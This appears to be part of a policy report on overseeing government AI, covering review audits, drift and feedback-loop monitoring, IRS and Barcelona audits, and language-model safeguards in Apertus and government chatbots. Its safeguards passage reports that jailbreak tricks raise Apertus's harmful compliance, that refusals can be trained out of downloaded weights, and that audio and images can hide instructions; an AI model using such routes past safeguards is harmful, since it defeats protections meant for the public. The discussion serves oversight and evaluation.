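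Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice may also help. Green points to experiments in which this improved the combined result of person and software. In the benefits office, an investigator could read the claim and note any concerns before opening the model's reasons. This takes little extra effort, but it works only if the software hides the reasons until the investigator has saved the note.

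Green opposes letting government software decide without human review, and proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two steps. First, the agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human review works. It may not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, regardless of who checks the output. Second, the public must be able to examine the justification, and the agency may not start using the system until it receives democratic approval.

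The first step would improve most impact assessments, which let an agency list human review as a precaution without testing it. The second is harder to carry out. Elected bodies have limited time, and a majority may approve a system that mostly harms a minority. Approval before launch also can't help an applicant with an unusual case that nobody foresaw, so the office would still need a reviewer. But requiring approval would put the decision to adopt a system on record, making it harder for leaders to blame staff later.

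### Telling real review from a rubber stamp

Auditors often start with the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. Under European data protection guidance, a reviewer who almost never disagrees is a sign that the software is making the decision. But the right rate depends on the system. About one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts was wrong in the year to September 2025, so officers who accepted 99.5% of them could have judged every alert correctly. At the benefits office, where six in ten flags are wrong, accepting 99.5% would mean that nobody was checking.

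A high override rate is weak evidence that investigators are exercising independent judgment. If 600 of a system's 1,000 flags are wrong, an investigator who clears 100 at random will clear about 60 wrong flags and 40 correct ones, and the 10% override rate will look like independent judgment. As Green argues, a system that needs constant overriding should be improved or withdrawn.

The audit trail gives a second measure, because it can record when an investigator opened a file, which documents she looked at and when she decided. If she decides most cases within a minute, she can't have read those files. A long review is weaker evidence of care, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. The office should also look at how review times vary. A reviewer who spends nine minutes on both simple and complicated claims may be working to a quota.

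The best test of whether investigators check the system's flags is to plant cases whose right answer the office already knows. The office could take old claims that careful investigators have closed, change the identifying details, and mix them with the new flags. Investigators should know that the office does this, but not which cases are tests. The office must remove each test case before anyone acts on it. The test cases must include correct flags as well as wrong ones, or an investigator could get them all right by clearing everything.

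Suppose the office plants 50 wrong flags and 50 correct ones a year, ten for each investigator. The table shows what it might find if its investigators worked in three different ways.

| How investigators work | Override rate on real flags | Typical time per flag | Planted wrong flags cleared | Planted correct flags cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They read the files | 44% | 50 minutes | 35 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
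| They guess | 44% | 10 minutes | 22 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| They accept nearly everything | 2% | 1 minute | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The override rate is the same in the first two rows, but only the investigators who read the files can tell a wrong flag from a correct one. At an hour each, the 100 planted cases increase review time by a tenth. The sample is large enough to judge the office but not any one investigator, who sees only ten of the cases. With 35 out of 50, the office's true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

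Planted cases can also reveal whether investigators trust the system's flags more for some applicants than for others. The office can prepare two versions of a claim that differ only in the applicant's nationality and give them to different investigators. If investigators clear the flag more often for one nationality across many pairs, they are adding a bias of their own. Ordinary override figures would not show this, because real claims differ in too many other ways.

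The office should share the results with the investigators. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. If investigators still can't tell wrong flags from correct ones after more time and training, the office should stop listing human review as a safeguard in its impact assessment and decide whether the model is good enough to use without it.

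## Monitoring a system after launch

The benefits office's planted cases test its investigators, but they don't test whether the model still works as well as it did at launch. A model can get worse even if no one changes it, so the office has to keep measuring performance for as long as it uses the model.

| What to watch | Example at the benefits office | When the office knows | What a change may mean |
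|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applications with no income figure | The same day | A new form, a broken data feed or different applicants |
| Outputs | About 83 flags a month | The same day | Different applicants, or a threshold that someone moved |
| Errors by group | Wrong flags in each district | After investigators close the files | One group bears more of the mistakes |
| Overrides | Share of flags that reviewers clear | Within days | A worse model, or reviewers who have changed how they work |
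| Complaints | Appeals and angry phone calls | Weeks or months later | Harm that the other figures miss |
| Unusual use | Look-ups that belong to no case | The same day | Abuse or function creep |

The measures available soonest are also the hardest to interpret. The office receives about 833 applications a month and the model flags a tenth of them, so chance alone will rarely push the monthly number of flags below 57 or above 109. If the model flags 130 applications in March, the office knows by 1 April that something has changed, but not whether the extra flags are wrong.

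The benefits office can answer that question from closed investigations, though the first ones to close can mislead. Managers at the IRS, the US tax agency, say audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner than audits that change the tax bill. An early count therefore makes the selection look worse than it is. The office should compare March's flags with February's after three months in each case.

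### Drift

Drift can start when the mix of applicants changes. If a large factory closes, hundreds of people with steady work histories apply at once, and the training data may include few people like them. Drift can also start when the rules change. Suppose an undeclared second job used to be a good sign of a wrong claim, and a new law lets claimants keep small jobs without declaring them. The applications look the same, so a check on inputs would not detect a problem, but many of the flags are now wrong. Bias can shift too, as it did when Amsterdam's Smart Check went from a trial run to a live pilot.

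*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), repeats GAO's advice on drift. An agency should decide how much drift it will accept, based on what the system does and the risk it poses. It should write that range down and retrain the model if the drift goes beyond it.

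The IRS retrains its model for mid-sized companies every year on the newest tax returns. This keeps the model up to date with changes in the law and the economy, but retraining has limits. The model looks for figures that differ from what the rest of the return would suggest. If thousands of companies began to overstate the same deduction, retraining could lead the model to treat the overstated figure as normal, and the IRS would have to discover the problem through audits.

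### Feedback loops and the cases nobody checked

In a feedback loop, a system learns only from the cases it chose, so its results seem to confirm its past choices. Suppose the benefits office serves two districts with 5,000 applications each and equally honest applicants. Caseworkers investigated 600 files in the north and 400 in the south, and found a problem in a quarter of the files they investigated in each district. The records show 150 problems in the north and 100 in the south. A model that treats every uninvestigated application as sound will rate northern applications one and a half times as risky as southern ones.

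If the model then flags 800 northern files and 200 southern ones, and a quarter in each region still have a problem, its next version will learn from 200 problems in the north and 50 in the south. The north will look four times as risky as the south. The false discovery rate stays at 75%, so an office that watched only that figure would never notice the skew.

Checking a random sample of unflagged applications breaks the feedback loop, because the model's output doesn't determine which of them are selected. If investigators check 300 of the year's 9,000 unflagged applications, chosen at random at 25 a month, they should find about ten that warrant investigation. That would suggest about 300 missed cases among the 9,000, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 550. The ten files may also show a kind of false claim that the model has never learned to recognise.

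Investigating the sample takes 1,500 hours a year, at five hours per file. The office could cut this to about 300 hours by giving each file a one-hour check and investigating further only where something looks wrong, but it would miss some problems. It should also tell these applicants that it chose them at random, and keep paying them.

The IRS already does something similar through its National Research Program, which audits a sample of returns meant to represent all taxpayers. The agency has also been reviewing some of the large partnership returns that its model rated as free of risk. But FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes a pilot in which AI helped choose the research sample, and the IRS had not finished documenting how. The agency needs to know how likely each return was to be selected before it can use such a sample to draw conclusions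 about all taxpayers.

### An alarm for the benefits office

The office's usual false discovery rate is 60%, but the monthly figure will vary by chance. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points

A common rule raises an alarm when a reading falls more than three standard deviations from the usual value. For one month of 83 flags, the limits are about 44% and 76%. If the true rate has not changed, a false alarm will occur about once in 30 years, but real changes also go unnoticed. The table shows what happens if the true rate rises to 70%.

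| Period | Flags | Alarm limits | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 83 | 44% to 76% | About 10% |
| Three months | 250 | 51% to 69% | About 58% |
| Six months | 500 | 53% to 67% | About 96% |
| One year | 1,000 | 55% to 65% | Over 99% |

An office that waited for the yearly figure would almost certainly notice the rise, but by then it would have wrongly flagged about 100 more people than usual. A rolling three-month figure is a reasonable compromise. The office can also add warning lines at two standard deviations, which are 49% and 71% for a single month. If the true rate were 70%, nearly half of all months would cross a warning line. These lines would also produce a false warning about once every two years, which is tolerable if a warning only prompts someone to look.

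Smaller groups need longer monitoring periods. If one group receives 200 of the year's flags, its limits for the whole year are about 50% and 70%. The office could miss a serious rise in errors against that group while the overall figure stays steady.

### The tax agency's audit models

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had trained its models on current returns instead of the results of past audits. This largely keeps the models from reproducing auditors' past choices, but it also prevents them from learning when a recommendation repeatedly leads auditors to find nothing wrong. One model estimates what each line of a person's return should contain and recommends the three most suspicious items to an auditor. Others look for unusual returns among mid-sized companies and large partnerships.

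TIGTA recommended that the IRS use closed audits to refine the models. If a type of item rarely leads to a change in tax, the IRS should set the models to stop flagging it, and if auditors keep finding a problem that the models miss, the IRS should train the models to detect it. This is good advice, but auditors will check an item less often once the models drop it, and the IRS may not notice if taxpayers start to abuse it. The agency should therefore keep checking a few dropped items at random.

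The larger failure was that the IRS could not show whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced. It had tested them before launch, and had compared the model for individual returns with human classifiers in a controlled pilot, but it had no adequate process for checking results afterwards. The division running the company model had no specific data on the audits that followed its launch in March 2021. Company audits take more than a year on average, and the first 82 partnership audits were still open. Slow audits are a good explanation for the lack of results from the partnership model, but a weak one for the company model, which had been in use for almost four years when TIGTA finished its work.

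The choice of measure also matters. In an IRS pilot, another model for selecting individual returns to audit brought in more tax per hour of audit work, but more of its audits found nothing wrong. An agency that measured only revenue would have judged the pilot a success. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

The IRS accepted all three of TIGTA's recommendations, two of them subject to staffing and expected guidance from the Treasury. TIGTA lists the recommendations as open.

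TIGTA reviewed the agency's AI again in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, issued on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that four of five AI uses had no documents on testing. Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. Without a documented baseline, nobody can later tell how far the data have drifted. The IRS agreed to improve its records and said it would complete impact assessments of its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline.

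### Chat tools that nobody measured

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) covers chat tools that answer questions about tax debts and missing returns. A chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and can transfer the taxpayer to a live chat with an employee. The chatbot doesn't use generative AI, but an agency would have to monitor a language model in the same ways.

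The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without having assessed whether the live chat or the chatbot was accurate or effective. The agency said in an internal document that the chatbot had reduced phone calls, but it could not support this claim. The chatbot ended some sessions with two survey questions and thanked people for feedback that would "help improve our service", but IRS officials told auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

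The figures managers did look at were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allowed three. A likely cause was employees leaving finished chats open. The records for 2023 and 2024 also contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew the totals didn't match but had not found out why. The reports suggested that over half of chats went unresolved, but the data were too poor for TIGTA to give a precise number.

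TIGTA auditors tested the chatbot by typing in 53 words and phrases. For 44 of them, it either didn't recognise the term or gave a poor answer. It didn't recognise "Debit Card", and it returned computer code for some terms. The auditors also followed 206 paths through the menus and found that 29 responses needed improvement, some because of broken links. The IRS could have run the same simple test at any time since it launched the chatbot in December 2021.

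IRS managers accepted all nine recommendations and said they had already corrected the broken links and poor answers. Several of their other promises are vaguer. For example, the IRS plans to "identify options" for checking the accuracy of the chat data and then make recommendations. An inspector should ask to see a corrected report before treating that item as done.

### Following job seekers through a whole system

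An agency can monitor a model closely and still miss unfairness elsewhere in the process. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a service that matches job seekers with employers. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, runs the service with search software from TalentClue. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. It included whether each candidate was registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded, but not the software's scores.

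| Stage | What happens | What the agency could not see or did not record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends its requirements | Whether anyone checked them for discrimination |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes the vacancy | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Which ones the analyst chose |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks candidates | How it does so |
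| 5. Results | The analyst receives some of the profiles | Who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | The reasons |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Outcomes, which the agency did not collect systematically |

Overall, the service looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. But the hiring figure is the least reliable, because the agency had no regular way to learn what employers did with a shortlist.

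The shortlists looked worse, with 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men shortlisted for full-time jobs. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was about 0.76, below the 0.80 that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. Women did slightly better than men in part-time jobs. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, and about 1 for jobs paying less. Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors.

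The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist 3.5% of the time, but that figure is based on only 285 entries, so it is a reason to investigate and not a reliable measure.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would have narrowed the gap to about 3.3 points if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. Women's relative position therefore seems to have improved, perhaps because different people applied or analysts worked differently. An audit of either year alone would not have shown this change.

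TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditors its matching method, the weight it puts on each factor, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and a quarter of entries had no gender. Galdón-Clavell therefore can't say whether the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the gaps, or whether equally qualified women were disadvantaged.

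The audit recommends continuous monitoring and contracts that require suppliers to give auditors what they need. Galdón-Clavell's employer, Eticas, carries out such audits and could gain from continuous monitoring, but the missing records are a strong reason to adopt both recommendations. The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, from 2 December 2027 under an agreement reached in May 2026. Suppliers can't do this alone because public bodies hold much of the evidence, such as records of who reached a shortlist.

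### Turning a reading into an action

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers that an agency would set in advance and that would automatically tighten controls or suspend the system. The idea is untested in that form, but it extends a pilot's stopping conditions to a system in daily use. The benefits office might adopt these triggers.

| Reading | Action | Who acts |
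|---|---|---|
| One month's false discovery rate outside 49% to 71%, or fewer than 57 or more than 109 flags | Investigate: check the data feeds and read 20 wrong flags within a week | The monitoring owner |
| A three-month rate above 69%, or a confirmed false positive share in one group over 1.25 times another's | Restrict: give every flag a one-hour check before opening an investigation, and raise the threshold if that helps | The monitoring owner, who tells the head of the office |
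| A three-month rate of 75% or more, or no improvement after three months of restriction | Suspend: caseworkers choose the files again | An official without a savings target |

At 75%, the model does no better than the caseworkers did before it was introduced. Suspension should take effect unless the official signs a written reason for continuing. The official could then keep the whole programme running despite a broken data feed, but not by failing to act.

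Every trigger needs a named owner with the time to read the figures, access to the supplier's data and the authority to act. The IRS chat programme had managers, reports and a supplier, but its mismatched totals remained unexplained. Technical staff asked the supplier in July 2025 to find the error behind the impossible figures, and both were still looking for it in December. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem at the IRS, where several bodies oversaw individual AI uses but none managed AI investments across the agency.

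The IRS now has a policy that names the official who must monitor high-impact AI after launch, but the name can go out of date. In March 2025, the IRS closed the office that was helping to write its AI strategy, and work on the strategy stopped. The benefits office should assign the duty to a post, name a deputy, and require a handover before anyone abolishes either job.

### What small agencies can do

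A town with 100 flags a year gets little help from statistical alarms, because even over a full year the limits for its share of wrong flags would run from about 45% to 75%. It would do better to read all 60 or so wrong flags and look for a common cause, such as one employer's faulty payroll records. It can also treat any serious harm, such as a wrongly stopped payment, as a trigger by itself.

Ten towns that use the same product could pool their results and get limits as narrow as those of an office with 1,000 flags. Each town would still have to read its own complaints, because the pooled figure could hide a fault in one town's data. Before signing the contract, the towns could also negotiate together for the supplier's test results and notice of every software update.

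Some checks take little staff time. One employee can type 50 common questions into a chatbot every month and note which answers are wrong. Another can check two randomly chosen files a week that the system did not flag. A year of these checks covers about 100 files. That is too few to estimate precisely how much the system misses, but enough to have a good chance of finding a problem that affects one file in 30.

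## Safeguards in language models that governments build or buy

Monitoring a language model is harder than monitoring a fraud score, because nobody can list in advance everything the model might write. If the benefits office adds a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, the chatbot could misstate a rule, reveal someone's income or help a fraudster write a convincing claim. The developer that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the office itself can each guard against these problems at different points.

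### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can first keep private information, such as bank details, out of the training data, so that the model can't repeat it. They can then train the model to decline certain requests. In 2026 federal investigators found such refusals unreliable in leading commercial models, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

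Filters are separate programs that check a question before the model receives it, or an answer before the user sees it. Like fraud models, they can flag more legitimate cases than bad ones when bad cases are rare. Suppose claimants ask 20,000 questions a year, 20 of which seek help that the office must not give. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 18 bad questions and about 200 legitimate ones. It also won't catch a plausible mistake, such as a wrong income limit, because the sentence looks as harmless as a correct one.

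An account system lets the operator control access and suspend users. A contract or licence states which uses the supplier forbids. Both work best when the developer runs the service. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a private copy.

| Safeguard | When the developer runs the service | When anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
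| Training data | The developer decides what to leave out | Still works, unless someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them at any time | A skilled user can remove them by further training |
| Filters | Cover every user | Cover only the services whose operators install them |
| Account system | The developer can suspend anyone | Each operator controls only its own users |
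| Contract or licence | The developer can cut off a customer who breaks it | Still binds users, but the developer may never learn of a breach |

### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus is the main example of a language model built by public institutions. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. EPFL's *Apertus* describes the model's design, weights, training data and methods as open, under a licence that allows commercial use. The model has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights).

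The developers' first rule was to respect websites that refuse AI training. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs may collect. Most developers who check this file do so only when they collect a page. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes checking the files again in January 2025 for up to two million of the sites that supplied the most text. If a site now blocked AI programs, the developers removed its pages from every collection back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

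The rule protects website owners better than the people mentioned on their sites. If someone else's site publishes your address, you can't opt that site out. The developers also treated text as usable when they couldn't obtain a site's file, so the owners of sites that had closed by 2025 couldn't opt out.

To remove personal data, software searched for email addresses, internet addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. These are easy to find because they have a fixed format. The search didn't cover names, home addresses or medical histories, which have no fixed format. The developers didn't search mathematics or computer code because the software raised too many false alarms there.

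They also scored web pages for toxic content in nine languages and removed the worst 5% in each. A fixed share is simple to apply, but it leaves half the toxic pages in a language where 10% are toxic, and most of the pages it removes are harmless in a language where only 1% are toxic.

Following the rules made the model somewhat less capable. In a trial with the smaller model, the developers removed examples with overly restrictive licences from the data used to teach it to follow instructions. Its average score across the 13 published tests fell by about 7%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report a fall of 5.8%, but this looks like a mistake because the two averages they cite are identical to the scores on one of the 13 tests. Outsiders can check this because the full table is public.

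### Keeping the model from reciting its training data

A language model is normally trained to predict every word of its training text, and may learn to reproduce frequently repeated passages word for word. The Apertus developers used a method called Goldfish loss, which does not train the model to predict about 2% of the tokens (words or parts of words). Whether a token is skipped depends on a calculation on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped whenever a passage recurs, and the model is never trained to predict the whole passage.

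To test the method, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. On average, the overlap was no greater than for passages the model had never seen.

Despite this method, the model closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, that appear across the web in slightly different layouts. An extra line break can change which tokens the software skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. It could memorise a person's details in the same way if they appear on many websites, though the developers tested only books. A public body that plans to train Apertus further on its own files should add a few invented records to them and then check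 whether the model reproduces those records.

### Teaching it how to behave

Apertus's developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping people in control. For questions on which people's values differ, they used another language model, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. They then trained Apertus to prefer answers with high scores. On these questions, Apertus therefore learned the charter as Qwen interpreted it. The instructions given to Qwen are public, so critics can rerun the scoring with a different model.

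The developers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Among those who weren't neutral, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow each principle. This is weak evidence of public consent, because few people would object to principles such as giving clear and accurate answers. The developers also didn't ask respondents what they thought of the answers Apertus gives.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues then measured refusals with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For some of the tested models, the table shows the percentage of requests each one complied with.

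| Model | All requests | Direct requests | Requests using known tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Apertus refuses most direct harmful requests but complies much more often when users try to trick it. Its developers chose not to work on making the model harder to trick, partly because anyone can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy. They expect whoever runs a service to add filters. That is reasonable for a developer, but a town that puts Apertus on its website without filters lacks a safeguard the developers assumed it would have. EuroLLM, another fully open model, did far better, so openness doesn't explain Apertus's weak result.

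In another test, the refusals worked about equally well in all 12 languages. The larger model's scores on requests about crime ranged from 38 to 44 (lower is better). But the training data covered 1,811 languages, and most of them have no safety test.

Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July, also accepts images and sound, which gives attackers new places to hide instructions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they tested for this risk by hand before release, along with cyberattacks, false health advice and defamation of private people. The smaller model went through a final stage of training on the charter that the larger one skipped, so an office that picks the larger model for its better answers shouldn't assume it behaves like the smaller one.

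### Full inspection, but no recall

An auditor can search Apertus's training data for a leaked document, or repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. With a commercial service, the supplier may have changed the model in the meantime. A public body can also run Apertus on its own computers. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the Swiss canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents this way, so the text never goes to a commercial provider.

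A model that is open to inspection can still be biased. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the Swiss model Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Openness helps researchers look for the cause of these biases, but it doesn't correct them.

In exchange, the developers gave up control over who uses the model. Apertus passed four million downloads within a year, according to *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), though some users probably downloaded it many times. The developers can't recall any of these copies. Before people download version 1.5, the developers ask them to accept an acceptable use policy and leave an email address, which lets the developers announce updates. These steps won't stop someone who lies or who gets the model from another user, as the licence allows.

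Deleting personal data is hard for the same reason. On the information page for the first version, *Apertus 70B 2509*, the developers told users to watch for a filter that would remove the data of people who had asked for deletion. The page for the new version, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still offers no filter. Instead, the developers promise to act on requests in new versions, at least twice a year, and advise users to download each one. Someone who asks just after a release may wait six months, and copies that nobody updates will never change. A filter would have been faster, but it too would have worked only where operators installed it.

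Openness can also help criminals. In *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) points out that the abilities that help defenders against cyberattacks also help attackers. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring full openness may increase misuse.

The best reply to the concern that criminals could misuse Apertus is that they can already download better models. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 beat it on most of the general tests in its own technical report. This argument is weaker for small languages, where Apertus may have few rivals. Its developers recognised that it could help someone write propaganda in such languages, tested for this by hand, and found nothing that justified delaying the release.

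A public body that runs Apertus for its own staff can restore most of the controls that the developers gave up by releasing the model openly. A benefits office, for example, could require a login, record each question and check answers with a filter. These measures would protect the office's own service but not copies of the model that others run.

Sanders and Schneier (2026) also object in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that citizens have less say over Apertus than they would over a public water company, because its developers deliberately keep the publicly funded project largely independent of political institutions. But that independence protects the model from a minister who wants flattering answers. An elected body could approve the charter and leave the training to the scientists. The developers have said they want broader public participation in revising the charter.

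The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Spain's public model, ALIA, with a focus on the country's official languages and released it in January 2025. Sanders and Schneier describe a rocky reception, followed in December by a version better trained to follow instructions. The Apertus developers' tests included Salamandra, a smaller model from the same centre. Salamandra complied with 14.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 35.2% for the Apertus model of similar size. On another test, Salamandra wrote toxic text in 4.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the Apertus model. Since each model did better on one of the tests, a buyer needs to know which failure would do more harm in its own service.

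### Two government chatbots

The most common harm from a government chatbot is probably a wrong answer to an ordinary question. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to advise business owners. The news outlet The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both practices are generally illegal in the city.

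The reporters chose their questions, so their examples show that the chatbot could give unlawful advice but not how often it did. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning that its answers might be wrong and weren't legal advice. Such a warning does little to protect a worker whose employer trusted the answer. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, said that month that he planned to shut the chatbot down.

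The city could have found these errors by testing the chatbot on questions whose answers its lawyers already knew. If the benefits office tried 300 such questions and the chatbot got 15 wrong, the true error rate would plausibly be between 3% and 8%, or roughly 600 to 1,600 wrong answers at 20,000 questions a year. The office should also check each topic separately, because a chatbot that is right about opening hours and wrong about appeal deadlines could still have a good average. Where a mistake could cause someone to lose money or a home, the office can have the chatbot show the official page or pass the question to an employee.

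Britain's Government Digital Service moved more slowly, releasing GOV.UK Chat in stages. The chatbot uses the government's own web pages to answer questions. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the agency reported that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But it concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website, and that a few contained invented information.

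The team was right to distinguish usefulness from accuracy, since a shopkeeper who asked MyCity about tips might well have found its wrong answer useful. Before the next trial, which began in November 2024 and was open to up to 15,000 business users, the team added safeguards to stop its chatbot from answering certain kinds of question, such as those that invite it to take a political position. These safeguards can prevent embarrassing answers, but the team still has to check answers against the rules to know whether the advice is right.

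### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When a government buys a model, the supplier may try to limit its use by contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Defense Department would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions. Its January 2026 strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to GAO's October 2026 audit.

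After the two sides failed to agree, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

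The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company made the request on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The department argues that voters choose a government to decide how to defend the country, and that nobody elected Anthropic. In February, the department said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate its operational decisions. It also worries that a supplier could change or withdraw a model in the middle of an operation, while a commander is relying on it.

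Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. If he is right, the government could do much of what the company fears while keeping a promise to stay within the law.

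A supplier's limits on use are a fragile safeguard, although a supplier should be free to refuse work and often knows better than the customer where its product fails. The company can change its policy, or may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. The department can also buy a similar model from a competitor. Running a downloaded model would remove the supplier's control altogether. The department would no longer have to worry about the supplier withdrawing the model, but nobody outside the department could stop a forbidden use.

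The government is justified in taking its business elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Labelling the supplier a security risk is harder to justify, because it may discourage other companies from raising objections. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to many companies besides Anthropic, since any company that can update a model or suspend an account has some influence over how the model behaves. Congress could settle the main question by writing limits on both uses into law. Those limits would be set by elected representatives and would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary.

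### The department's own oversight

Without limits from suppliers, the department's own checks matter more, especially since the federal memorandum on high-impact AI does not cover national security systems. The department calls its approach Responsible AI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets policy, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

GAO found that this arrangement had too few staff and too few meetings. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the others while the department was restructuring it. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 remained unfinished in April 2026.

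The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on generative AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing while building its own oversight system. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter defining roles or how often it must meet.

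GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, in the summer of 2025.

| Question about the chosen use | Yes | No | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after launch? | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In four of the ten cases, officials said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. An inspector would therefore have nothing to test those four systems against. This doesn't prove that they are unsafe, because a system can meet a principle that its paperwork doesn't mention. Nine of the ten, however, had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher.

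Oversight has also moved further from the defence department's leadership. The chief AI officer used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but since August 2025 has reported to the official in charge of research and engineering. This may help engineers adopt good practice early, but it also puts the person who might slow a project down under someone whose job is to get projects built.

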